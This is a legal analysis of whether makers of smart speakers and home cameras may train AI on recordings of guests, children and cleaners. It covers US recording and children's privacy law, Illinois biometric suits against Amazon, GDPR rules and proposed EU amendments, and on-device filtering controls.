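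The friend's legal position depends most on which state's law applies. Where one person's consent is enough, the host's agreement probably defeats the claim unless a court accepts that training is a tort and that the maker recorded the remark for that purpose. In California or Washington, the host can't consent for the friend. If the friend didn't know that the smart speaker could record the conversation, silence shouldn't count as consent. If the host had explained that the smart speaker sometimes records by mistake, a Washington court might apply the reasoning it used for Tesoriero.

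Owners also face some legal risk. O'Connell warns firms that their clients could sue them directly over a notetaker, and section 632 likewise applies to whoever uses the recording device. Lack of intent is a good defense for an owner whose speaker wakes by mistake, but not for an owner in California who leaves a camera's microphone on to hear what the cleaner says on the phone.

A product team seldom knows who is in the room or what the host told them, so it can't apply a different rule to each person. It usually knows which state the device is in, so it could exclude bystanders' speech from training in all-party states only. But even in a one-party state, it would need to know whether the owner was part of each conversation. Requiring the consent of everyone audible, wherever the device is, would be simpler and would avoid having to guess.

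## Checking the rules on children's data and voiceprints

A seven-year-old can't validly agree to have their recordings used for training, and in the United States a federal rule gives that decision to the child's parents. Some states also restrict voiceprints for speakers of any age, and Illinois has the strictest law. Both kinds of rule can apply to requests that someone makes to a device on purpose, which recording law mostly doesn't restrict.

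### When the children's rule covers a home device

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, known as COPPA after the 1998 act behind it, protects children under 13. It applies to online services directed to children and to any other service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. Whether a service is child-directed depends on factors such as its subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising and evidence about its audience, according to *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

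Amazon's Echo Dot Kids clearly comes under the rule because it is a smart speaker sold for children. An ordinary kitchen speaker usually comes under it only once the maker actually knows that a child is using the speaker. The maker knows this if a profile includes the child's birth date, but probably not if the only evidence is a high-pitched voice in a recording that nobody has played.

Personal information includes any audio, photograph or video containing a child's voice or image, so a recording of a child requesting a song counts even if the child never gives a name. Before collecting it, the operator must obtain verifiable parental consent, which means making reasonable efforts to tell a parent how it will use the information and to check that the person who agrees is the child's parent. The parent can sign a form, use a payment card, speak to trained staff, or submit photo identification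 that the operator compares with the parent's face. If the operator won't disclose the information to anyone else, it can obtain consent by email or text message with a further confirmation. Tapping "agree" on a speaker's general terms does not meet these requirements.

The rule has a narrow exception that lets an operator respond to a child's specific spoken request without parental consent. The operator must collect no personal information besides the audio, use the audio only to respond to the request, disclose it to nobody and delete it immediately afterwards. It must also describe the practice in its online notice. The exception grew out of a 2017 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule. The FTC reasoned that some children need spoken commands because they can't write yet, and it saw little risk if a company used the audio only in place of written words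 and then deleted it.

The exception covers a speaker that transcribes a child's request for a song, plays the song and deletes the audio. It doesn't cover using the audio for training, which is a separate purpose. Keeping only the transcript for training is still risky, because information from a child becomes personal information once the operator combines it with an identifier, such as the device's serial number. The exception also depends on a request from the child, so it doesn't cover accidental activations or a child talking in the background while the owner sets a timer.

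### What changed in 2025

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended these requirements, effective 23 June 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

The amendments added voiceprints, faceprints and gait patterns to the list of personal information. A household robot could use gait patterns to recognise people. Companies wanted the rule to cover only biometric data that an operator uses to recognise someone. The FTC instead covered data that "can be used" for this, partly because the narrower wording might encourage companies to collect sensitive data and keep it for later. A child's voiceprint is therefore a biometric identifier even if the device's maker never uses it to recognise the child. But the FTC dropped a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data", since some of that data can't identify anyone, so a measurement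 of how loudly a child speaks is not a biometric identifier.

The FTC's rule now explicitly bars operators from keeping children's information indefinitely. Operators must publish a policy that gives their purposes, their business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. These purposes can include improving the service. The FTC had proposed to prohibit keeping information "for a secondary purpose", but it removed the phrase after companies asked whether product improvement would count as one. It explained that it had meant only purposes the operator hadn't disclosed.

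The FTC's wording on AI is strictest when an operator discloses a child's information to a third party to train or develop AI. The FTC decided that this disclosure is not integral to a service, so the operator needs separate parental consent. A maker that trains its own model also needs parental consent, but can ask for it together with consent to collect the recordings.

| What the maker does with a child's song request | What COPPA requires if it covers the device |
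|---|---|
| Plays the song and immediately deletes the audio | An online notice |
| Keeps the recording to train its own model | Parental consent after notice of this use, and a deletion deadline |
| Gives the recording to another company to train AI | The same, plus separate consent to the disclosure |
| Makes a voiceprint of the child | Parental consent first, even if it soon deletes the voiceprint |

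Parents may want to refuse training but still let their child use the speaker. A maker can't make access depend on consent to disclosures to third parties that aren't integral to the service. It's less clear whether a maker can require consent to its own training. COPPA prohibits operators from requiring a child to provide more information than is reasonably necessary for an activity, even if a parent consents. A maker could argue that it isn't asking for anything more, since the child says the same few words whether the maker deletes them or trains on them. A parent could answer that playing a song doesn't require a stored recording.

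### The 2023 Alexa case

In May 2023, the government sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf over Alexa. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts forever by default, even if a child had not used the profile for years. When a parent deleted a recording, the play button and the text disappeared from the screen, but until mid-2019 Amazon allegedly kept the transcript and still used it to improve Alexa. For about a year, 30,000 employees could access Alexa users' recordings, and the government alleged that about half had no business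 need for that access.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: responding to commands, letting parents review them, and improving Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that responding to a command takes only a few seconds and that the other purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. It agreed that the recordings were useful for training. Because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable data bank" for teaching Alexa to understand children.

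The FTC's legal claims against Amazon were about storing children's data indefinitely and failing to delete it, not about training itself. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau did mention training, saying that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The FTC's advice to businesses after the case also stopped short of banning training with children's data, telling them not to use it "secretly" to feed algorithms. A company that tells parents about training, gets their consent and sets a reasonable deadline for deletion is in a much stronger position than Amazon was.

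The settlement required Amazon to pay a $25 million civil penalty, or about $31 for each of the 800,000 profiles. Amazon would take in that amount in about 35 minutes, based on the annual revenue of $380 billion given in the complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) also required Amazon to set up a process to find child profiles unused for 18 months. Amazon then had 90 days to delete the children's personal information, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again. It also had to notify parents of this change, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

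Amazon must also delete information when a parent asks, and can't use deleted information to create or improve any "data product", which includes AI models. But the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let Amazon keep using data products made before the deletion, so a model already trained on a child's recording can stay in use after the recording is deleted. Some other FTC settlements have made companies delete models. The Amazon order also requires a 20-year privacy programme, but only for location data from the Alexa app.

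Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching its children's service on Alexa, and that it required verifiable parental consent before anyone could turn the service on. It also said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly so parents could see how their children used Alexa and partly to improve its services.

### A classmate who comes to play

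COPPA requires consent from a parent of the child whose information the operator collects, and it has no exception for visiting friends. If a classmate of the seven-year-old asks a children's speaker for a joke, the maker can't assume that the unfamiliar voice belongs to an adult, because the FTC requires operators to treat everyone who uses a service aimed mainly at children as a child. The maker can answer under the audio exception and delete the recording. If it saves the request in the host child's profile and trains on it, it has used the classmate's voice with permission from the host child's parent but not from the classmate's.

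The maker's best defence is that the rule requires only reasonable efforts given the available technology, and that no technology can find the parents of an unknown child. A regulator could reply that if the maker can't find the parents, it should not keep the recording. The Alexa case didn't settle this because it focused on children with profiles.

The classmate has less protection if the device is an ordinary kitchen speaker, because its maker usually has no duty to investigate users' ages. This gives makers a reason not to check for children. If software labels a voice as a child's in order to understand it better, the maker may then have actual knowledge that it is recording a child, and all the duties that follow. It isn't clear whether an automatic guess counts as actual knowledge, particularly when the software is often wrong.

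COPPA gives the classmate's parents a right to review and delete what their child provided. To use that right, they would have to learn that the recording exists and prove they are the child's parents. If the maker refused, the parents couldn't sue under COPPA, which the FTC and state attorneys general enforce. The parents might still have a claim under recording law.

### Written permission in Illinois

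The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets individuals sue, and it protects adults as well as children. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also obtain a written release and publish a policy on retention and destruction. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) explains that people can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. A recording alone isn't normally a voiceprint, so the law applies only when a company makes one from it.

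Wilcosky v. Amazon, which began in 2019, concerns the voice ID that Alexa uses to tell people apart. To enrol, people read several phrases aloud in the Alexa app and authorised Amazon to "create, use, improve, and store" their voice ID. The plaintiffs allege that this permission wasn't valid because the prompts never mentioned a voiceprint or biometric data. They also accuse Amazon of profiting from the data and disclosing it without consent.

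On 6 November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon acknowledged that about 1.18 million Alexa users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. At $1,000 per negligent violation, one violation for each of those users would cost Amazon about $1.18 billion.

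Valderrama could certify this class because its members had gone through the same enrolment process and seen the same disclosures. The non-registrants in Garner had no such shared experience, and a dinner guest who never enrolled would have the same difficulty. Valderrama also rejected one plaintiff as a class representative because he had enrolled years after the lawsuit began and should have known what enrolment involved. Lasnik had reasoned similarly when he found that Tesoriero consented to false wakes after she sued.

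Certification doesn't mean that Amazon broke the law. Lawyers at Duane Morris expect the company to argue that its voice ID is not a voiceprint under the act, a question Valderrama left for later. Mediation failed in February 2026, and a federal appeals court refused to review the certification in March. Levine reported that the case had not settled as of 7 October and that the two sides had scheduled another mediation for 29 October.

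### Lawsuits by people who never enrolled

Rogers v. Amazon, filed in Illinois on 12 May 2026, goes beyond stored voice IDs to the models themselves. The six plaintiffs are broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators rather than people recorded at home. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon extracted voiceprints from their published work to train the models behind Alexa+ and other voice products. The plaintiffs say these voiceprints are now part of the models' parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They want the court to order Amazon to destroy or retrain the models.

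The plaintiffs also allege that Amazon's documentation for two of its business products uses the word "voiceprint" for what those products extract. If so, Amazon will find it harder to argue that its voice products don't create voiceprints, although Wilcosky concerns different products.

If a court accepted the theory about parameters, a maker might need a written release from everyone in its training recordings, including the friend at dinner. But the theory is stronger for a model that can imitate a particular narrator than for one that turns speech into text. A speech recogniser trained on millions of people may contain nothing that could identify the friend's voice. The plaintiffs' complaint only alleges that a model can identify the people it learned from, and they would need technical evidence to prove it.

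Cameras raise the same question about faces. In 2026, Virginia residents filed a proposed class action alleging that Google's Nest cameras and doorbells scan passers-by and store their faceprints without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* describes a second lawsuit, which alleges that Google takes biometric data from millions of passers-by and that the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces". Google advises owners that they may need visitors' consent, but someone whose doorbell faces the street can't ask everyone who walks past.

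### Recognising people in order to exclude them

These laws complicate the obvious way to keep bystanders out of training data, which is to learn the child's and the friend's voices and remove any recording that contains them. The maker would need parental consent before making the child's voiceprint and, in Illinois, a written release from the friend.

Companies asked the FTC for an exception to its children's privacy rule for biometric data that they delete promptly, which would have helped with age checks and security. Opponents answered that outsiders can't easily verify deletion and that criminals could steal even briefly stored data. In 2025 the FTC decided against the exception, and it also declined to let operators estimate age from children's photographs without parental consent. The rule's text in the eCFR in August 2026 contained neither exception.

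Industry groups raised a reasonable concern with the FTC that strict treatment of biometric data could hold back speech-based apps for children with disabilities and tools that protect accounts. The FTC replied that the groups had not produced evidence of the costs, and that the rule requires only notice and consent. This is a fair answer when a parent is setting up an account, but it doesn't help when the device records a classmate whose parents the maker can't reach.

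A maker could instead enrol only adults who agree to training and discard everyone else's speech, so that it stores no voiceprints of bystanders. However, the software would still have to measure an unfamiliar voice to find that it doesn't match anyone enrolled. A plaintiff could argue that this measurement is a voiceprint, even if it exists only briefly, because it could identify the speaker. The maker could answer that it learns only that the speaker isn't enrolled. Wilcosky may not resolve this, since the case is about people who enrolled.

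Software could also sort voices into adults and children without identifying anyone. An age category isn't a voiceprint, but a recording of a child's voice is still the child's personal information. If the maker checks the speaker's age on its servers, it is arguably using the audio for something other than the child's request, and the audio exception would not apply. The FTC seems unlikely to pursue a company that deletes the audio immediately after the check, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it won't.

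Doing the check inside the speaker reduces the risk. Some companies argued to the FTC that COPPA doesn't cover a photograph processed only on a person's device, because nobody collects it online. The argument came up in a debate about cartoon avatars, which the FTC resolved on other grounds. A maker can use the same argument, but can't assume the FTC accepted it.

### The seven-year-old, the classmate and the cleaner

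If the owner has created a child profile for the seven-year-old, the kitchen speaker's maker needs parental consent and must say if it plans to train on the recordings. Without a profile, the maker may not know that it is recording a child, and the Alexa order's automatic deletion won't apply. COPPA gives its rights to parents rather than account holders, so the partner can also ask to review and delete the child's recordings, but has no such right under COPPA over their own requests to the speaker.

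The classmate's recordings should stay out of training unless the maker has reached the classmate's own parents. Since the maker will almost never do so, its product team should plan to answer the classmate's request and delete the audio. The team should apply the same rule to any voice on a children's device that it can't confidently match to a child whose parent agreed to training.

COPPA doesn't protect the cleaner, because she is an adult. In Illinois, a maker would need her written release before creating her voiceprint, and she could sue if it didn't get one. In other states, she would have to check whether a biometric law exists and whether it lets her sue. A voiceprint is also more of a risk for her than for the friend, because if the same company made the speakers in all eight homes, it could use her voiceprint to link her recordings and work out where she is each day of the week.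 A maker that asks her to enrol so that it can exclude her should first explain how it would prevent this.

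## Checking European data protection law

In the European Union, a maker may be allowed to record someone but not to train on the recording. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, meaning information about anyone who can be identified. A partner who asks the kitchen speaker for a recipe has almost no claim under American recording law, but in Europe the maker still has to justify keeping that request for training. The same applies to the dinner guest's remark, even if the maker doesn't know the guest's name, because the host may say it at the table and other people could recognise the voice.

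### The owner's exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This household exemption lets people film a birthday party without having to comply with the regulation.

The leading case on the limits of the household exemption in European data protection law involved František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose family had suffered years of attacks by unknown people. Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house to film the entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. After someone broke a window with a catapult, the footage helped identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the recording was legal, and the Czech data protection authority fined Ryneš.

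The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in 2014 that the exemption didn't cover the camera because it filmed a public space. Courthouse News quotes the court as saying the camera was "directed outwards from the private setting" of the person using it. Losing the exemption didn't make the camera illegal. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014), the law still allowed for Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family's property, health and lives. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the GDPR repeats the exemption in the same words.

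An owner whose doorbell camera films the street has to comply with the GDPR, but one with a smart speaker in the kitchen probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies when an owner leaves a camera running to supervise a cleaner, because the owner is then acting more like an employer than a family member.

The exemption doesn't help the maker in any of these cases. It covers only individuals, and a company that improves a product for sale isn't carrying out a household activity. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation also applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. So the owner may replay the friend's remark at home without breaking the GDPR, but the maker needs a legal basis to copy it into a training set.

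Makers commonly tell owners to warn their guests, but an owner who is exempt from the GDPR has no duty under it to warn anyone. The maker therefore can't assume that someone else is meeting its legal obligations.

### Permission to take sound from the device

A maker also has to comply with Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. A company needs consent from the subscriber or user before it stores or reads information on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

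The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) apply this rule to smart speakers. The exception covers taking sound from the speaker to set a timer, but not to train a model. The owner, as the subscriber, can consent to taking it for training, and the rule doesn't clearly require the friend's consent as well. But the owner's consent only lets the maker take information from the device, and doesn't provide a legal basis under the GDPR for using what the friend said.

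The EDPB divides users into three groups, as CMS explains. Registered users set up the account, non-registered users knowingly talk to an assistant that someone else configured, and accidental users don't realise they are using one. The partner and the seven-year-old are non-registered users. The friend whose conversation causes a false wake is an accidental user. The cleaner on the phone to her doctor fits none of the groups well, because she isn't using the assistant.

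The EDPB's rule that only registered users can consent to training therefore excludes the partner, the child and the friend. Lexgo reports that the maker should also delete personal data immediately after carrying out a command, unless it has another legal basis for keeping the data. The same applies to data from an accidental activation. A maker that followed this advice would delete the friend's remark before it reached a training set. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them enforce the GDPR.

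### The legitimate-interests test

The main alternative to consent is legitimate interests, which lets a company use personal data without permission when its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. In Opinion 28/2024, on AI models in general, the EDPB (2024) noted that the GDPR doesn't rank one legal basis above another, so legitimate interests can cover training. But according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a company can't treat it as the default and must first pass a three-step test.

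The opinion differs in scope from the older guidelines on voice assistants, which seem to conflict with it because they call for consent. The opinion covers models trained on data from any source, including web pages, to which the device rule may not apply. The guidelines concern data that a maker takes from a device in someone's home. A maker of household AI that cites the opinion therefore still has to deal with the device rule.

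To pass the purpose test, the maker needs a lawful, specific and real interest. According to the National Law Review, one of the EDPB's examples is a conversational agent that assists users. A maker that wants its speaker to understand people in noisy kitchens should therefore pass easily.

The **necessity** test requires the maker to show that it can't achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. This is hard to show for the friend's remark, because consenting owners and paid volunteers can supply plenty of conversation. Necessity is easier to argue for false wakes, which are hard to stage. But to stop the speaker from responding to "Alex" as if it were "Alexa", engineers need only the second or so of sound that triggered it, not the sentence about antidepressants that followed.

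**Balancing.** The maker then weighs its interest against the effect on the friend, taking account of what the friend could reasonably expect and any measures that reduce the harm. The friend has no relationship with the maker, was talking in a private home and didn't notice the speaker. The GDPR gives extra weight to children's interests, which makes training on the seven-year-old's requests harder to justify than training on the partner's.

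In a 2023 judgment on Meta, Facebook's owner, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights when Meta was processing so much data in ways they couldn't reasonably expect, particularly if the user was a child. Those users had accounts with Meta, unlike many of the people a household AI might record, who have no account with its maker.

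### The best arguments on each side

Makers have the strongest case when they use recordings narrowly. Suppose a maker keeps two seconds of sound around each false wake, removes the account details, deletes the clip after 30 days, and uses it only to train the software that detects the wake word. The friend loses very little, and the next guest is less likely to be recorded. To ask for consent, the maker would have to identify the friend, which would be more intrusive than the training. Ryneš shows that European law can let people record others without their consent for a good enough reason.

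In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne also found, on a preliminary review, that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for Meta to train AI on adult users' public posts. It refused to issue an urgent order stopping the training.

The best argument against allowing this training is that the friend can't use the safeguards that make it fair. Meta's users had chosen to post in public, and Meta had told them about the training and given them a way to object. The EDPB's examples of safeguards include an unconditional opt-out from the outset, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, but an opt-out helps only people who know about the training. The maker also can't tell whether a recording contains something private without processing it first.

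The argument against training a general speech or language model on dinner conversation is much stronger, because the maker has other sources of data and the friend has no way to refuse. The two-second clip is less clear-cut, and a regulator could reasonably accept it. The maker would still need the owner's consent under the device rule.

### Health remarks and voiceprints

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, sexual life and a few other subjects unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. A maker could therefore have the right to train on a dinner conversation in general but not on a remark about someone's antidepressants.

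In the Meta judgment, the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data, such as health information, applies whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items, a single one brings the whole set under the prohibition. A maker with millions of kitchen recordings can be almost certain that some mention an illness. It needs either a reliable way to find and remove those recordings or explicit consent from the people they are about.

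Voiceprints are also sensitive data when a company uses them to identify someone, so the maker needs explicit consent. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* reports that, under the EDPB's draft, users must have an equivalent way to use the assistant without a voiceprint, and the voiceprint should stay on their own device. If the maker asked the partner to enrol a voiceprint so that the speaker could tell the partner from the guests, the speaker would have to be just as useful if the partner refused.

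### Telling people the maker can't identify

People have a right to know who is collecting their data and why. The GDPR has two sets of rules on when a company must tell them:

| | Article 13: data collected from the person | Article 14: data obtained from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **When the company must inform the person** | When it collects the data | Within a reasonable time, usually a month at most |
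| **If informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort** | No exception | The company may be excused |

Makers would much prefer Article 14, because finding every dinner guest would take enormous effort. In December 2025, the CJEU made that position harder to defend in a case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm, who wore body cameras that recorded images and sound throughout their shifts. Pingen (2026) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* that the cameras soon recorded over the footage unless an inspector saved it. Sweden's privacy authority had fined the transport company 16 million kronor in 2021 for several breaches.

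The court decided that Article 13 applied. A company collects data directly from a passenger when its camera records them, even if the passenger hands over no information and doesn't know about the camera. PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules* reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Medina, had taken this view in an earlier opinion. The company can put the most important facts on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025).

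No court has yet applied the ruling to a smart speaker. The friend's words reach the maker through a microphone it designed. That looks much more like the inspector's camera than like data bought from another company, although a maker could argue that it gets its recordings from the owner's account and not from the friend. A maker also can't put up signs in a stranger's kitchen, as a transport company can on its own trains, but it does control the speaker's casing, lights and voice.

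A light that comes on during recording helps, but it doesn't tell a visiting friend which company is recording or that training is one of the purposes. A maker could print both facts on the speaker, with a code that leads to the full notice, or supply a card for the front door. The printed text wouldn't help much if the speaker were hidden from view. Terés and Agustinoy write that, under the EDPB's guidelines, makers should inform people about their rights when someone switches the assistant on, and at the latest when it processes the first user's request, so a friend who visits a year later would miss that notice.

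If a maker can't find a workable way to inform visitors, it can still answer their requests with a short notice on the device, but it has a much weaker case for keeping their words for training.

### Objecting and asking for deletion

If a maker relies on legitimate interests, the friend can object for reasons connected with their own situation. Unless the maker has compelling grounds to continue, it must then stop using the data and usually has to delete it.

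Finding a particular visitor's recording is difficult. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone. If the company can't identify the person, the GDPR suspends their rights to see, correct and delete data until they supply enough detail to be identified. It doesn't suspend the right to object, so a maker can't use visitors' anonymity as a reason to have no process for objections.

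The friend might write to the maker that they were at the owner's flat on Saturday between seven and eleven. With the owner's help, the maker could find the recordings from those hours and remove them from the training set without anyone listening to them. The friend shouldn't have to supply a voice sample to have the recordings removed. This approach works only if the friend knows about the recording, is willing to involve the owner, and writes before the next training run.

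After training, the legal position depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. Slaughter and May report that the EDPB considered three scenarios in which a developer had used data unlawfully. In the first, the developer keeps using a model that still contains personal data, and in the second, another company uses it. In the third, the developer has made the model anonymous, so the GDPR no longer covers its use unless someone feeds it new personal data. A developer that claims a model is anonymous needs evidence that people can't extract personal data from it, and IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* advises documenting that evidence. The EDPB says regulators can order a company to erase the dataset or, if that is proportionate, the model.

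### The French inquiry into Siri

In 2019, Hamburg's data protection authority moved to stop Google's staff and contractors from listening to Assistant recordings, and Google paused the practice across the EU.

The current French case also began with people listening to recordings. In 2019, Thomas Le Bonniec worked in Ireland for Globe Technical Services, an Apple subcontractor, where he listened to thousands of Siri recordings to help improve the assistant. He said the recordings could reveal intimate moments and identify the people speaking, according to a Politico article quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint based on his testimony in February 2025, and the complaint led to a class action in France.

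Paris prosecutors confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Siri and had given the case to a cybercrime police unit, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Apple's Siri following complaint* (2025). Apple denies misusing the data, and SC Media's *France opens probe into Apple's Siri data practices* reports that the company said it had never used Siri recordings for marketing profiles. That answers only part of the complaint, which is about listening and storage. Le Bonniec wants the investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it keeps them. The answers would matter to bystanders, who have no account where they could check for recordings.

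An open investigation doesn't show that Apple broke the law, and the events behind it are seven years old. Apple now stores audio only if the owner opts in. The inquiry is important for other makers because criminal prosecutors are handling it, not only a privacy regulator.

### Germany's stricter rules on secret recording

Some countries have criminal laws that apply alongside the GDPR. Section 201 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority, or to use such a recording, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. One participant can't authorise it for everybody else, so a host's agreement wouldn't cover a visiting friend. The offence requires intent, which protects the maker when a smart speaker starts recording by mistake. Prosecutors could argue that the maker acts intentionally when it later uses a recording it knows was accidental,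 but it isn't clear that the section covers the use of accidental recordings.

Germany also bans devices that look like ordinary objects and are intended for listening to people or filming them unnoticed. In 2017, the Federal Network Agency used this ban against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a wireless connection, and told parents to destroy it. A recognisable smart speaker with a light that shows when it is recording is unlikely to break the rule, but a maker that hides a microphone in a lamp or a soft toy takes a much greater risk.

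### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would have amended the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have had to show necessity, pass a balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

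The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the article in an April 2026 draft. Industry groups complained that the compromise mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital, the explanatory text before a law's binding articles. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that this would lead countries to interpret the rule differently. In September, the Irish presidency proposed a binding version, Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's teaching unions, urged governments to reject it, but the Council adopted it in its negotiating position on 21 October.

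The privacy group noyb thinks Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. noyb's *AI* (2026) points out that the article would apply even to "people who have never been customers of an AI company", which describes the friend. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly because it relies on the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. This reading fits the structure of the law better. The article would still help makers, because a regulator could no longer easily doubt that training is a legitimate purpose. The dispute would then be about necessity and balancing.

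The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. It refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, under which a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling enough grounds. The difference is small for a guest who doesn't know about the recording.

The Council would also add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company couldn't collect such data on purpose and would have to delete whatever it found. If deletion was technically impossible, Cornelißen explains, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The remark about antidepressants might qualify, since the maker was trying to collect a request for a timer. But Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that an earlier draft excluded data collected through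 "prompts" from the exception. If the final law did the same, makers would have to decide whether a remark in the background of a spoken request is part of the prompt.

Under another change, pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers, would no longer count as personal for a recipient that can't work out who the people are. A speaker maker could then pass transcripts from the example household to a robot developer, which could use them outside the GDPR. The speaker maker would still need its own legal basis.

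The device rule may limit all of this. The Council kept it in the ePrivacy Directive and listed the purposes that need no consent, such as security and providing a service the user requested. Cornelißen's list of these purposes doesn't include training AI. A maker might gain a clearer basis under the GDPR for using the friend's words but still need the owner's consent to take them from the device.

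None of this is law yet. Parliament had no position when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the agreement in late October. Parliament expects to adopt one in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations on the final text can start only after that. For now, a maker choosing its training data has to follow the existing rules.

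### Records a maker should be able to show

The GDPR makes companies responsible for proving that they comply, so a maker should be able to produce documents written before the training began. A regulator or a court could ask for these:

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Data map | Which recordings reach training, separated into deliberate requests, background speech, false wakes and continuous sensing |
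| Device consent | When the owner agreed to training, in what words, and that the speaker worked as well for owners who refused |
| Legitimate-interests assessment | Why volunteers' recordings weren't enough, with separate balancing for the partner, child, cleaner and friend |
| Impact assessment | The risks to people in the home and what the maker did about them, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses |
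| Sensitive-data checks | How the maker finds remarks about health and similar subjects, and how many its checks miss |
| Notices | What a visitor can see or hear in the room, not only what the owner sees in the app |
| Objections and deletions | How many people without accounts asked, how long the maker took, and whether it acted before the next training run |
| Model history | Which datasets went into each version of a model, and any tests behind a claim that it is anonymous |

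A regulator could test these records by triggering a false wake on a volunteer's speaker at a known time, then asking the maker where the recording went, what legal basis covered each use, and which models were trained on it. If the maker can't trace a recording when it knows the device and the minute, it is unlikely to find the friend's recording.

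## Filtering bystanders out before data leaves the home

A maker that never receives the friend's remark about antidepressants doesn't have to justify keeping it or find it later. Several controls can keep bystanders' speech and images inside the home, or remove part of them before the device sends anything. The table lists these controls in roughly the order they would apply to a recording, and assumes that each works as designed.

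| Control | False wakes | Incidental capture | Continuous sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute button or camera shutter | Blocks them while in use | Blocks it, but nobody can use the device | Blocks it while in use |
| Second wake-word check in the device | Blocks most | Misses it | Misses it |
| Full on-device processing | Keeps the audio at home | Keeps the audio at home | Keeps audio and video at home |
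| Speaker filter | Blocks bystanders' voices but passes the owner's | Blocks separate speech, often misses overlapping speech | Blocks voices, misses images |
| Redaction | Removes some details, keeps the voice | Removes some details, keeps the voice | Removes some spoken details |
| Blurring | No effect on sound | No effect on sound | Hides faces |
| Sensors that avoid speech | Unsuitable for a voice assistant | Unsuitable for a voice assistant | Remove most words, keep household routines |

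### Mute buttons and recording lights

A mute button that cuts the microphone's power is the most dependable of these controls, because it doesn't rely on software to recognise anyone. But somebody has to press it before the conversation starts, and the smart speaker can't respond to voice requests, such as setting a timer, until the microphone is turned back on. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes, cites earlier research in which users often weren't confident that privacy controls worked. Unplugging the device removes that doubt, and a guest can see that it is unplugged.

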